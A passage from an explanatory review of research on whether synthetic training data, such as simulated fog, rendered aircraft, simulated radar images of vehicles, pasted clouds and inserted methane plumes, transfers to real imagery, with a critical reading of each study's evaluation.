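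Both mixing methods filled at least part of the coverage gap, since training on real images alone gave a worst-group accuracy of only 30.6%. The two-stage method did best on real images even though its synthetic-to-real gap, D, was larger than the first method's, so a small D is not a good target in itself.

Removing the clue is probably only part of why the two-stage method works, and finishing on real images seems to matter too. When Qraitem and colleagues reversed the stages, which keeps real and synthetic images apart just as well, they got 59.6%, about the same as the better mixing method. A few real images also often help a detector trained on synthetic ones, and Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest they may do so by correcting shortcuts based on the generator's artifacts.

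### Choosing a model by its synthetic score

Developers usually try several generators, proportions of synthetic data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and keep whichever scores best. If they rank the candidates by synthetic score, they favour a large D as much as a large R, because S = R + D. Suppose the real scores (R) and values of D of ten candidates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 points respectively. On average, the candidate with the highest synthetic score will be 6.9 points above the mean synthetic score, with 1.4 of those points coming from a higher real score and 5.5 from a higher D.

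Aryashad and colleagues' two fog-removal networks are a small example, since the one with the better synthetic score did worse on real fog. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found the same problem in robot navigation when they built a virtual copy of a real space and compared how well robots found their way through each. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between success in simulation and success in reality was only 0.18. At that correlation, the best of ten candidates in simulation would perform about 0.3 standard deviations above average in reality, compared with about 1.5 for a candidate chosen by real performance. Kadian and colleagues then adjusted the simulator until its results predicted real ones well, but they needed real robot runs to do this.

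Stein and colleagues compared training sets that were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% synthetic by testing the resulting models on real camouflaged vehicles, and 25% was best overall. A larger share could easily have scored best on a test made with the same image editor as the synthetic training images. They chose checkpoints using validation images of vehicles without camouflage, which they list as a limitation because the checkpoint that does best on those images may not do best on camouflaged vehicles.

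Real validation data can also mislead if it comes from the wrong condition. *On the Physical Plausibility and Distribution Alignment for Sim-to-Real RF Positioning* (2026) studied models that locate a device from radio signals. Choosing models by their error on streets already in the training data favoured long training, because overfitting to those streets does no harm there. On test data from the same streets, the best model, which had first trained on synthetic data covering a whole city, had an error of 37.9 metres, compared with 123.8 metres without any synthetic data. On streets held out of training, two variants that used less extensive synthetic data did significantly better than a model trained on real data alone, but none of the models with city-wide synthetic data did. Kulynych and colleagues ask for labeled test data that represents the target distribution, which is stricter than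 only requiring real data.

### Artificial corruptions and natural change

Researchers often test an image model's robustness to bad conditions synthetically, using a program to add noise, blur, or simulated fog and snow to ordinary test photographs. These altered photographs are easy to produce. Training on similar alterations can raise the model's test score, but the photographs a model processes in actual use also differ from its training data in other ways.

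Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, checked whether robustness to corruptions goes along with robustness to natural changes. They evaluated 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, under 213 conditions. Classifiers that do better on ordinary photographs tend to do better on everything, so a simple comparison of scores would have made the two kinds of robustness look related. Taori and colleagues removed this effect by defining effective robustness as

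ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy under the changed condition, and β gives the acc₂ that is usual for a classifier with that acc₁. Suppose classifiers with 80% accuracy on the standard test usually score 68% on a new set of photographs. One that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

One of the natural changes was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. Effective robustness on corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Several classifiers were unusually robust to corruptions but hardly more robust than usual on the new photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural changes, and even that did not always work.

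Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness on new datasets better than the average of all corruptions did. But classifiers trained on brightness changes did not become much more robust on new datasets. A synthetic test may therefore rank existing models fairly well but stop being informative once developers train on it.

A low correlation with ImageNetV2 does not show how well simulated fog stands in for real fog, because ImageNetV2 is not a collection of foggy or snowy pictures. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial and real conditions more directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same ordinary street images, and scored them on 15 artificial corruptions and on real photographs of fog, snow, rain and night.

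The average score on the corruptions tracked the score on the real photographs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.759. Individual conditions differed widely:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost, made by laying a picture of frost over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Simulated snow was the best predictor, although it doesn't look much like real snow. A corruption's name and appearance are evidently poor guides to whether it will work as a test.

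Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) conclude that corruptions are a reliable substitute when comparing models in general. Taori and colleagues are less optimistic, but the two conclusions are compatible. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, so some of the agreement may come from better models doing better everywhere, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed.

More recent generators can also produce image changes much closer to natural ones than added noise or blur, and training on those changes sometimes improves performance on real data. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a classifier fine-tuned on equal parts ImageNet photographs and generated images of altered conditions did better on a real dataset with such changes, without a significant loss on ImageNet. The baseline was the original classifier with no further training, so part of the gain could come from the extra training alone.

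Stein and colleagues used a better control. They trained a detector on 360 real photographs of vehicles without camouflage, plus copies to which an image editor had added foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage (which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor). Adding the copies raised mAP on 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 out of 100. Another detector, trained for about as long on copies with black bars drawn across them, reached 62.6. Nearly half of the improvement could therefore come from practice with partly hidden vehicles, and the realistic camouflage added the other 7.3 points.

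The overall gain hid a possible loss on the 69 photographs of multi-spectral camouflage, a type the editor reproduced poorly. On these photographs, mAP fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though the spread between runs was about as large as the fall. After Stein and colleagues adapted the editor using 14 real photographs of this camouflage, mAP rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when half the training images were synthetic.

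## Do synthetic objects help find rare targets in satellite and radar images?

Developers can photograph camouflaged vehicles from the ground, but to find a rare military aircraft from space, they depend on the images satellites happen to have recorded, which may include only a handful of examples.

The objects are also small. WorldView-3, a commercial imaging satellite, records one pixel for every 0.31 to 0.39 metres on the ground. A 17-metre fighter is therefore about 50 pixels long, in a scene that is often 16,000 pixels on each side. Two types of fighter may differ in only a few pixels. An aircraft's appearance also changes with the satellite's viewing angle, the height of the sun, the season and the surface it stands on. Another sensor would record the same aircraft with different sharpness and colour.

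One solution is to render the whole scene. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) used a simulator from the company AI.Reverie that built 15 airfields from map data and overhead images. It placed aircraft on them in a game engine and varied the weather, vegetation, sunlight and viewing angle, producing 50,000 images with about 630,000 aircraft. The simulator records where it places each aircraft, so people didn't have to label them. The collection also has 253 real WorldView-3 scenes of 112 places, in which people labeled about 14,700 aircraft by hand.

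Shermeyer and colleagues trained detectors on the real images, on 45,000 synthetic ones, or on the synthetic images followed by about a tenth of the real ones. They tested all the detectors on real images. The table gives mAP out of 100 for one of their two networks, and the other had similar results.

| Training data | Finding aircraft | Finding civil transports and sorting them by size |
|---|---|---|
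| Real | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Synthetic | 54.9 | 35.9 |
| Synthetic, then a tenth of the real | 69.2 | 63.1 |

A detector trained only on synthetic images performed much worse than one trained on all the real images, and it sometimes mistook snow patches, ground markings and airport vehicles for aircraft. Further training on a tenth of the real images brought its score to within about 6 to 7% of the other detector's.

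Simulation may therefore save a lot of labeling, but we can't tell how much from this experiment. Shermeyer and colleagues did not report results for a detector trained on the tenth of the real images alone, which might have scored nearly as well. Their categories were also common ones. The test images were real, but some showed airfields that also appeared in the training set on other dates.

### Rare aircraft and extra crops

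In *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 1*, Van Etten used part of the same collection to study rare types. He chose 14 types of Russian and Chinese military aircraft and grouped 85 other types into a fifteenth class. He deliberately made some of the 14 rare by moving most of their images to the test set. The number of real training examples then ranged from 6 for the MiG-29 to 236 for the Chengdu J-7. Most of the synthetic aircraft were of the rare types.

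The test set had 7,396 real aircraft, with at least 80 in each of the 15 classes. Van Etten scored the detectors by mean F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses aircraft or reports false ones. The score is averaged over the classes, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

Van Etten started with 2,086 small tiles cut from the real images. Adding 969 synthetic tiles raised mean F1 by 1.8 standard errors, but it also made the training set 46% larger. He therefore replaced the synthetic tiles with 969 more real ones, cut from the same satellite scenes, centred on the rarest aircraft, and rotated, shifted or recoloured. With the same training settings, these tiles helped nearly as much as the synthetic ones.

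He also tried CycleGAN, a network that restyles synthetic images to look more like real ones. Restyling made no overall difference when he added the synthetic tiles to the original real ones, but it helped when he added them to the extra crops as well, for a total of 4,024 tiles. The model trained on that mixture scored 0.44, while the best model trained only on real data scored 0.39, each with an error of 0.02. One of the models trained only on real data also had 4,024 tiles, so the size of the training set does not explain the difference.

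Van Etten puts the gain at about two standard errors and calls it "not exactly a massive statistical difference", especially after seven experiments. Luck alone would produce a lead that large in a single comparison about 2% of the time. He tried four training sets with synthetic aircraft, and with four independent comparisons, luck would produce at least one such lead about 9% of the time.

The results by aircraft type are more encouraging. In a follow-up, *Synthesizing Robustness YOLTv4 Results Part 2*, Van Etten reports that F1 for the MiG-29 rose more than twentyfold. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, it must have started below 0.05. Two other difficult types, the Yak-130 and the Su-27, also improved greatly. A rise of 0.05 in the average over 15 classes equals a total of 0.75 across those classes, so a few types going from near zero to moderate scores could account for all of it. Synthetic aircraft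 probably filled part of the gap for these types. However, this breakdown compares the best mixture with a model trained on only 3,055 tiles, so part of the improvement may come from the larger training set.

The same model also had a coverage gap for unfamiliar airfields. Of the 75 places in the test set, 30 had also appeared in the training set, on other days. The model scored 43% higher at those places than at the 45 new ones, a difference of 3.5 standard errors. By comparison, the best mixture had raised the overall score by about 13%. The difference between familiar and new places was small for most aircraft types and large for a few, such as the Xian H-6 bomber, so some of it may reflect which aircraft were parked where.

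### Simulated vehicles for radar

Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) makes images with microwaves, so it works at night and through cloud. An antenna on an aircraft or satellite sends out pulses and records their echoes, and the delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. To tell apart objects at the same distance, a computer combines echoes from many points along the flight path, imitating an antenna far too long to carry. "Synthetic" refers to this imitated antenna, so a SAR image of an actual tank is real data.

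In a radar image, a vehicle is a cluster of bright points on a grainy background. The brightest points come from plates that face the radar and from corners that reflect the pulse straight back. Turning the vehicle a few degrees, rotating its turret or attaching a fuel drum can change the whole pattern. A training set therefore needs images of every vehicle from every direction and in many configurations, but developers often have no access to the vehicles they most want to recognize.

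Researchers usually test on MSTAR, a public collection of airborne radar images of military and other heavy vehicles. SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) pairs measured images of ten vehicle types with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues trained classifiers only on SAMPLE's simulated images, and the classifiers recognized the vehicles in its measured images with almost 95% accuracy.

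But Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) pointed out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that the test was unusually easy. (ATR is automatic target recognition.) SAMPLE's creators simulated the exact vehicles that the radar had measured, and used notes and photographs from the measurement campaign to add details. They also shifted each measured image so that its vehicle lined up with the one in the matching simulated image. Nobody could do that in practice, because choosing the matching image requires knowing which vehicle was measured. Although the test images were real recordings, SAMPLE does not provide a real test in the strict sense, because information about those images went into the generator.

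Camus and colleagues made the test slightly harder by putting the measured vehicles back in their original positions and adding measured images of other variants of two types, the T72 tank and the BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle. They then retrained Inkawhich and colleagues' classifiers with and without random shifts of the training images. The shifts should make a classifier less sensitive to position. The table shows accuracy for three training methods.

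| Training method | Original test | Harder test | Harder test, with random shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special technique | 63.8% | 33.6% | 38.5% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.1% | 47.9% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.5% | 47.0% | 66.1% |

(Label smoothing makes the training labels less absolute, dropout randomly switches off parts of the network, and adversarial training alters each image slightly in the way that most misleads the classifier.)

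In the table, the single-model results fall from 89.5% to 66.1%, which is large for such a modest change. Later papers describe a fall from 95% to 66%, which overstates it a little because the 95% came from averaging several models. The original test was also misleading about which method was better. Label smoothing was 1.6 points ahead of adversarial training on that test but 11.3 points behind on the harder one with random shifts.

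Measured training data has a similar weakness. When Camus and colleagues trained a classifier on measured images of one T72 variant, it recognized 93.4% of test images of that variant but only 71.6% of images of the others. For the BMP2, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.7%. The usual MSTAR test set shows the same vehicles in the same places as the training set, so the 95% accuracy that classifiers trained on measured images can reach on it is probably also too optimistic.

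### Off-the-shelf vehicle models

Camus and colleagues then simulated the MSTAR vehicles using 3D models from the internet. The models had many errors. For example, the truck was 40 centimetres too long, and the bulldozer's blade was raised, although it had rested on the ground during the measurements. The researchers' own company, Scalian DS, develops the simulator, MOCEM, for the French defence ministry.

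When trained on these images, the best of Inkawhich and colleagues' methods reached only 27% accuracy on measured MSTAR images, or 54% with random shifts. Training went smoothly every time, with no sign of this failure in the training results. Camus and colleagues raised accuracy to 75% with a larger network, adversarial training and domain randomisation, which here meant varying the radar's resolution and noise, the background and the vehicle's position.

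Simulators also simplify the physics in different ways. MOCEM searches the vehicle model for shapes that reflect strongly, such as plates and corners, and calculates each echo with a formula. Salsa, a newer program from the same company, traces rays as they bounce around the scene, so it needs no list of shapes to look for. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, preprint 2025, published 2026) ran both programs on the same off-the-shelf vehicle models and trained classifiers on the output in the same way. On 3,203 measured MSTAR images, accuracy was 80.6% with MOCEM, 86.4% with Salsa and 87.9% with both.

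The difference of almost six points between the simulators shows that the choice of simplification matters, even when the vehicle models are the same. The evidence that the two simulators complement each other is weaker. Combining them gained 1.6 points over Salsa alone, or about 50 more images classified correctly, but it also doubled the number of simulated images, which may explain the gain. The classifiers most often confused two similar tanks, labeling 20% of T72 images as T62s.

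This is much better evidence than the SAMPLE result, because the developers did not adjust the vehicle models to match the measured vehicles. But they copied the characteristics of the MSTAR radar and had been testing their methods on MSTAR for years, so they may have gradually fitted their choices to it. Camus and colleagues partly answer this concern with a blind trial on other vehicles and another radar, in which the team that made the synthetic data and trained the classifiers never saw the test data. Camus and colleagues describe the results as similar but give no figures.

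In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) later reached 87% accuracy on MSTAR with Salsa alone by simulating the ground more carefully. Radar pulses bounce between a vehicle and the surface under it, and the roughness of the surface affects the echo. Accuracy was 77.9% when the simulation left out these bounces, 79.4% with perfectly flat ground, and between 82.3% and 86.4% with rough ground, depending on which of nine surfaces was used. Choosing randomly among the nine during training gave 86.5%, and averaging five such models gave 87%. The random mixture was only about as accurate as the best single surface, but a developer without measured images would not know which surface was best.

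Camus and colleagues also conclude that training on varied ground makes a classifier more reliable on unfamiliar terrain. As far as they know, all the vehicles in MSTAR stood on the same field, so they tested this on simulated images instead. Classifiers trained on one surface lost about 3.7 points when tested on a different one, while those trained on all nine averaged 93.6% across surfaces. The conclusion is plausible, but the test images came from the same simulator as the training data, and the same approach scores about 7 points lower on measured images.

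### Inserted and generated objects

Unlike rendering a whole scene, compositing keeps the real background. The simplest method is to cut an object out of one image and paste it into another, but the pasted object keeps the lighting and sharpness of its source. *PDA++* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) first finds a position and direction that suit the scene, so that an aircraft does not end up on a roof or a ship on land. A generative model then redraws the object to match its new surroundings, and a further step adjusts its texture.

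The tests used two small collections, one with 330 optical training images covering 11 types of aircraft and the other with 50 radar training images containing ships. The table shows mean average precision (mAP) out of 100, averaged over four detectors. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half.

| Training data | Aircraft, optical images | Ships, radar images |
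|---|---|---|
| Real only | 61.5 | 78.8 |
| Real plus cut-and-paste | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| Real plus a general-purpose image editor | 64.4 | 81.6 |
| Real plus PDA++ | 79.2 | 82.9 |

For aircraft, simple pasting produced about three-quarters of the gain. The aircraft types were scarce, and even crude copies helped train the detectors. Pasting made ship detection worse, perhaps because a ship's radar echo depends so much on the sensor and viewing angle. PDA++ improved all four ship detectors, but half of the total improvement came from one detector, which gained 8.5 points.

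Making the inserted objects more realistic improved detection only slightly. Dong and colleagues measured realism by FID, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. FID for the optical images fell from 9.7 with an earlier version of the program to 6.3 with PDA++, but the aircraft score rose only from 78.5 to 79.2.

The tests used real images from two collections that the generator had not trained on. But the detectors' real training images came from the same two collections, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar sensors or regions.

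The same limit applies to *Grounding Synthetic Data Generation With Vision and Language Models* (Çağlar and Temizel, 2026), which used whole generated satellite scenes to train models that map land cover. The generators learned only from the training images. Adding 300,000 generated images to about 80,000 real ones raised average F1 from 76.5% to 77.7% on real images from the same satellite system. When 100,000 generated images replaced the real ones, F1 for tree cover fell by less than a point, but F1 for shrubs, a scarce class, fell from 46.8% to 36.9%. The larger drop for shrubs is consistent with generators' tendency to lose rare cases first.

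Two studies of detecting people in drone images did test in new places. In *Exploring the Impact of Synthetic Data for Aerial-view Human Detection*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on 20 to 200 real images from one collection, plus simulated people restyled to look real, then tested them on four other real collections. The simulated people helped less as more real images were added. In *Exploring the Potential of Synthetic Data to Replace Real Data*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that simulated people improved detection on all four collections. The size of the improvement varied, mainly because the simulated people affected the number of false alarms differently in each collection.

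The first of these studies also used the detector's internal representation of images to measure how far each person in the test images was from the training data. Adding simulated people to the training set brought most test cases closer but moved some much further away. With 50 real training images, these outliers raised the average distance in one test collection from 323 to 958. The comparison is rough because changing the training set also changes the internal representation. Still, an average detection score could easily hide worse detection of these people, who are the least like anything in the training set.

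## Do simulated clouds, gas plumes and sensor effects carry over to real satellite data?

Clouds and gas plumes are harder to simulate than aircraft because they have no fixed shape, and a sensor's own characteristics affect every pixel it records. Clouds are the most common problem because they cover about 55% of the Earth's land on average. Ebel, Meraner and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Cloud Removal*, trained a network to replace the cloudy parts of an image with a plausible view of the ground. The network uses a cloudy image from Sentinel-2, a European optical satellite, and a radar image of the same place, since clouds don't obscure radar.

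Ebel and colleagues collected real cloudy and clear images of 169 areas across all continents. Because earlier researchers had often used simulated clouds instead, the team also retrained its network on two kinds of synthetic cloud. For the first, they blended Perlin noise, a smooth computer-generated random pattern, into clear images. This changes every colour band equally, which real clouds don't do. For the second, they copied the clouds from real cloudy images and blended them into clear images of the same places.

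The table shows F1 for the version of the network trained on matched cloudy and clear images. The real test images came from ten areas outside the training set.

| Clouds in training | Tested on the same kind of synthetic cloud | Tested on real clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise | 0.368 | 0.262 |
| Pasted | 0.766 | 0.514 |
| Real | not tested | 0.557 |
| No network, clouds left in place | not tested | 0.267 |

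F1 here measures how realistic and varied the output images are, rather than detection accuracy as it usually does. It combines precision, the share of output images that resemble real cloud-free ones, with recall, the share of real cloud-free images that resemble some output. A network that always produced the same realistic image of a field would have high precision but almost no recall.

A developer who trained on pasted clouds and had only the synthetic test would expect a score of about 0.77 but get 0.51 on real clouds. Training on pasted clouds still gave about 85% of the improvement that training on real clouds gave over leaving the image alone. The network trained on noise clouds scored 0.368 on synthetic noise clouds, but on real clouds it did no better than an untouched cloudy image. Its synthetic-to-real gap was smaller than that of the network trained on pasted clouds (0.106 against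 0.252), so the size of the gap would have been a bad way to choose between them.

Part of the drop probably comes from differences between the tests. A program makes each synthetic cloudy image from the same clear image that serves as the correct answer, so the ground and light match exactly. In the real pairs, the satellite recorded the cloudy and clear images on different days. The experiment covered every combination of training and test data except training on real clouds and testing on synthetic ones, which would have shown how much easier the synthetic test is.

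The pasted clouds also needed a real cloudy image of each place, so anyone who can make them this way already has real pairs to train on. The experiment measures how much is lost by pasting clouds, but doesn't solve a shortage of data. Ebel and colleagues note that people can hardly tell the pasted clouds from real ones, but there was still some loss.

### Removing the cloud's appearance from the problem

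In *U-TILISE*, Stucker, Sainte Fare Garnot and Schindler (2023) trained a network to fill gaps in a series of images of one place, using the other images in the series. They made the training gaps by blanking out patches of clear images in the shapes of real clouds from other times or places, rather than imitating how clouds look. In use, a cloud detector marks the real clouds and a program blanks them in the same way. Because the network isn't trained on cloud colours, unrealistic ones can't mislead it.

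They measured errors by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(1/e)

where e is the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). An error of 0.1 gives 20 decibels (dB) and an error of 0.01 gives 40. On artificial gaps in places the network had not trained on, it scored 36.95 dB, compared with 35.67 dB for simple interpolation between the nearest clear images.

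Nobody can calculate this score for a real gap, because the exact appearance of the ground under the cloud at that moment is unknown. Stucker and colleagues inspected the results on real gaps by eye. The artificial gaps may be easier to fill than real ones. They affected at most half the images in a series, and the researchers discarded any series with fewer than five clear images. Discarding these series probably removed the cloudiest places, where gap filling would be most useful, from both the training and test sets.

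### Sharpening images from a different satellite

Sharpening satellite images has a similar problem, because no satellite records the same scene at two resolutions. Researchers usually shrink sharp images and train a network to restore the detail. But the images they want to sharpen come from another, coarser satellite, which also differs in colours and calibration.

In *Mind the Gap*, Kopeć, Jabłońska and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of that difference. They matched free Sentinel-2 images, which have 10-metre pixels, with commercial PlanetScope images, which have 3-metre pixels. They trained five kinds of diffusion model to sharpen shrunken PlanetScope images, then tested them on both shrunken PlanetScope images and real Sentinel-2 images. They also trained new models of the same five kinds on real pairs from the two satellites and tested these on Sentinel-2 images. The correct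 answer was always the original PlanetScope image.

The table shows the range over the five models. LPIPS compares images by the features that a neural network extracts from them, and lower values are better.

| Training data and test input | PSNR before sharpening | PSNR after | LPIPS before | LPIPS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, synthetic | 43.55 | 44.41 to 45.58 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
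| Synthetic, real | 16.88 | 16.70 to 16.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Real, real | 16.88 | 16.88 to 23.81 | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.37 |

Nearly all of the fall from about 45 dB to 17 dB was present before any model processed the images. The unsharpened input scores 43.55 dB on synthetic images and 16.88 dB on real ones, because the two satellites photograph a place on different days, in different light and with different instruments. Comparing each model's output with the unsharpened input cancels out this difference, as it would any constant difference between a synthetic and a real test. By that comparison, sharpening gained 0.9 to 2.0 dB on synthetic images and lost 0.15 to 0.18 dB on real ones.

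The models do worse on real images, a gap that the synthetic data hides. Kopeć and colleagues write that the models "fail catastrophically" on those images. That is too strong for such a small drop in PSNR, though LPIPS worsens more clearly.

Training on real pairs improved most of the scores, but one model gained nothing in PSNR and another got worse on LPIPS. Kopeć and colleagues attribute this to the models having to learn two tasks at once, adding detail and converting Sentinel-2's colours into PlanetScope's. The pairs were also very inconsistent. Before sharpening, some Sentinel-2 images matched their partners almost perfectly, at 44 dB, while others scored only 2 dB.

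PSNR is also biased here, because even a perfectly sharpened Sentinel-2 image would keep its own colours and light and so differ from the PlanetScope image. Kopeć and colleagues therefore added a practical test, mapping burned areas in 424 pairs of Sentinel-2 images taken before and after Californian wildfires. They scored the maps by dividing the area where the mapped and true burns overlap by the area that either covers.

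A mapping network trained on the original Sentinel-2 images scored 0.437. It scored slightly higher, between 0.453 and 0.473, on images sharpened by the synthetically trained models, but only 0.035 to 0.327 on images sharpened by the models trained on real pairs. Some of that drop must come from colours that were unfamiliar to the network. But retraining it on the sharpened images raised the scores only to between 0.279 and 0.419, still below the original, which supports Kopeć and colleagues' view that the models trained on real pairs add false detail.

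Retraining also removed most of the advantage of the synthetically trained models, which then scored between 0.412 and 0.448. So the burned-area test gives little reason to think that those models fill the gap. They may have done less harm simply because they changed the images less. The test does show that models with better image scores on real data can be much worse for the work the images are needed for.

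### Methane plumes in real scenes

Methane is invisible but absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths. EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station, can detect this absorption because it records light in 285 narrow bands. But finding plumes usually takes expert review because some surfaces and measurement errors look like methane.

Batchu, Conserva and colleagues (2026), in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning*, trained a model called MAPL-EMIT to find plumes automatically. They first simulated 3.6 million plumes as puffs of gas drifting in a turbulent wind. They then inserted the plumes into real EMIT scenes by dimming each band according to the amount of methane in the light's path. In simplified form,

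L_new = L_old × r^(x/x₀)

where L is the recorded light, x is the amount of methane added, and r is the fraction of light that gets through a reference amount x₀. The values of r come from a standard database of how gases absorb light. This is the same exponential law that Clear2Fog uses for fog, although fog also adds light of its own. Batchu and colleagues left out scattering and variations in water vapour and dust.

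Recall on synthetic plumes rose sharply with plume strength. The model detected 33% of the weakest plumes, which correspond to leaks of 125 to 250 kilograms an hour in a light wind. It detected just over half of those between 250 and 500 kilograms an hour, and 93% of the strongest, between 4,000 and 8,000. Precision rose from 0.80 for the weakest plumes to 0.97 for the strongest.

Batchu and colleagues then ran the model on 1,084 real scenes in which NASA's experts had marked 1,689 plumes, and it captured 84% of them. A marked plume counted as captured if it overlapped any part of a detected plume or a margin of about 1.1 kilometres around it, but the result was similar without the margin. The model also detected five of seven plumes that researchers had released deliberately, and possible plumes at 24 of the 25 landfills with the highest emissions. The deliberate releases are the clearest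 evidence because the researchers knew the gas was there, but five detections out of seven are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 96%.

The 84% can't be compared directly with the synthetic recall, because matching was stricter on the synthetic test and the experts had kept only plumes they were confident about, which were probably the stronger ones. The deliberate releases had medium strength. The claim that MAPL-EMIT can find much weaker leaks than earlier methods therefore rests mainly on synthetic plumes.

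### Counting false alarms without a complete answer key

False alarms are harder to count than captures. After filtering, MAPL-EMIT flagged 2,210 plumes in the 1,084 scenes, and about 67% of them matched the experts' plumes. The other 730 or so could be false alarms or real plumes that the experts missed or left out as too uncertain. Precision could therefore be anywhere from about 67% to 100%, and the catalogue alone can't narrow that range.

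To estimate precision more closely, Batchu and colleagues checked whether the light in each detected plume fitted methane's absorption pattern. About two-thirds of the unmatched plumes passed, which would put precision near 89%. The check isn't fully independent of the model because both use the same measurements and absorption pattern. A surface that absorbs light as methane does could therefore produce a false detection that also passes the check.

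The researchers also ran the model on 20,000 scenes where experts expected few plumes. It produced 1,513 detections, of which 355 passed the absorption check. The other 1,158 remained unconfirmed, about one for every 17 scenes, and most of them were over hills or dense forest. Batchu and colleagues treat 1,158 as an upper limit on false alarms, which holds only if all 355 detections that passed the check are real plumes.

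Batchu and colleagues had also tuned the settings for combining and filtering detections on the expert catalogue and on supposedly plume-free scenes, so the results on both may be somewhat optimistic. They say the model's success on real scenes indirectly confirms that the simulated plumes are realistic. It shows that the plumes are realistic enough to be useful, since the network learned to recognize plumes without any real plume labels. Determining whether they are better training data than the experts' plumes would take a matched control trained on the experts' plumes.

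### When a sister instrument already has real labels

MethaneSAT, a satellite built to measure methane from oil and gas regions, worked for only about fourteen months before its operators lost contact with it in June 2025. For *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing*, Pérez-Carrasco, Nasr and colleagues (2026) had 100 labeled plumes from the satellite and 1,050 from MethaneAIR, an airborne instrument with a similar design whose data goes through the same calculation of methane concentration. They also simulated 185 plumes with detailed models of air flow and inserted them into real MethaneSAT scenes.

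The researchers compared several ways of using this data. The table shows results on five test scenes with 22 labeled plumes, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Plumes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MethaneSAT only | 18 | 63 |
| MethaneAIR, then MethaneSAT | 22 | 15 |
| MethaneAIR, then MethaneSAT and synthetic together | 22 | 23 |
| MethaneAIR, then a gradual shift from mostly synthetic to all MethaneSAT | 22 | 24 |
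| MethaneAIR, then synthetic only | 14 | 24 |

The model in the second row is close to a matched control for those in the third and fourth, because all three started from the same MethaneAIR training and used the same real MethaneSAT scenes. Adding synthetic plumes gave no measurable benefit. The model without synthetic plumes already found almost all 22 plumes, so adding them couldn't have raised that number by much. It could have reduced false alarms, but false alarms increased.

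The increase might not recur in a larger test. One scene produced nine of the 15 false alarms in the second row, and the labels are conservative. On visual inspection, an expert judged one of the 15 to be a real methane enhancement, and another remained uncertain. Filtering out detections with implausible shapes and merging overlapping ones narrowed the gap, leaving 8 false alarms without synthetic plumes and 13 to 15 with them.

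The model trained on MethaneAIR data and then on synthetic plumes had about as many false alarms as the two mixed models. This fits the idea that the extra alarms came from the synthetic data, but Pérez-Carrasco and colleagues note that their experiments can't establish it. They also decline to conclude that synthetic data is harmful in general.

An earlier methane study had the opposite result. In *Detecting Methane Plumes using PRISMA*, Groshenry, Giron and colleagues (2022) had only 40 images, containing 75 plumes in total, from the Italian satellite PRISMA. They took the shapes of about 1,000 plumes from Sentinel-2 images, gave them methane values typical of PRISMA's plumes, and inserted them into real PRISMA scenes. A network trained only on these composites reached an F1 of 0.57 on real PRISMA plumes. A second network, trained on the original Sentinel-2 images and then adapted to PRISMA,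 reached 0.37. The second network found more of the plumes (53% against 42%), but only 28% of its detections were correct, compared with 88% for the first.

This comparison has weaknesses. Groshenry and colleagues took the typical methane values from labeled PRISMA plumes, and because there were only 75, some were probably also used in the test. They also retrained only the later layers of the second network, whereas Pérez-Carrasco and colleagues adapted all the layers of theirs. Even so, the difference in precision is large.

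### Possible reasons for the different results

None of these studies varied the likely causes one at a time, so any explanation of the pattern is an inference from projects that also differ in other ways.

One likely cause is how completely each simulation reproduces the condition missing from the real training data. Methane dims light in a well-measured pattern that is the same over a desert and a city. MAPL-EMIT's simulation was simplified, but it got this pattern right, and the pattern is what identifies methane. Perlin noise imitates the shapes of clouds but gets their colours wrong, and shrinking an image imitates the loss of detail but none of the other differences between two satellites.

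Real backgrounds probably help too, but they aren't enough, since the noise clouds were also laid over real images. The sensor the backgrounds come from also seems to matter. MAPL-EMIT trained on scenes with EMIT's own noise, stripes and confusing surfaces, and only the plumes were artificial. The sharpening models were meant to handle Sentinel-2 images but trained on PlanetScope images, so they couldn't learn what Sentinel-2 images look like.

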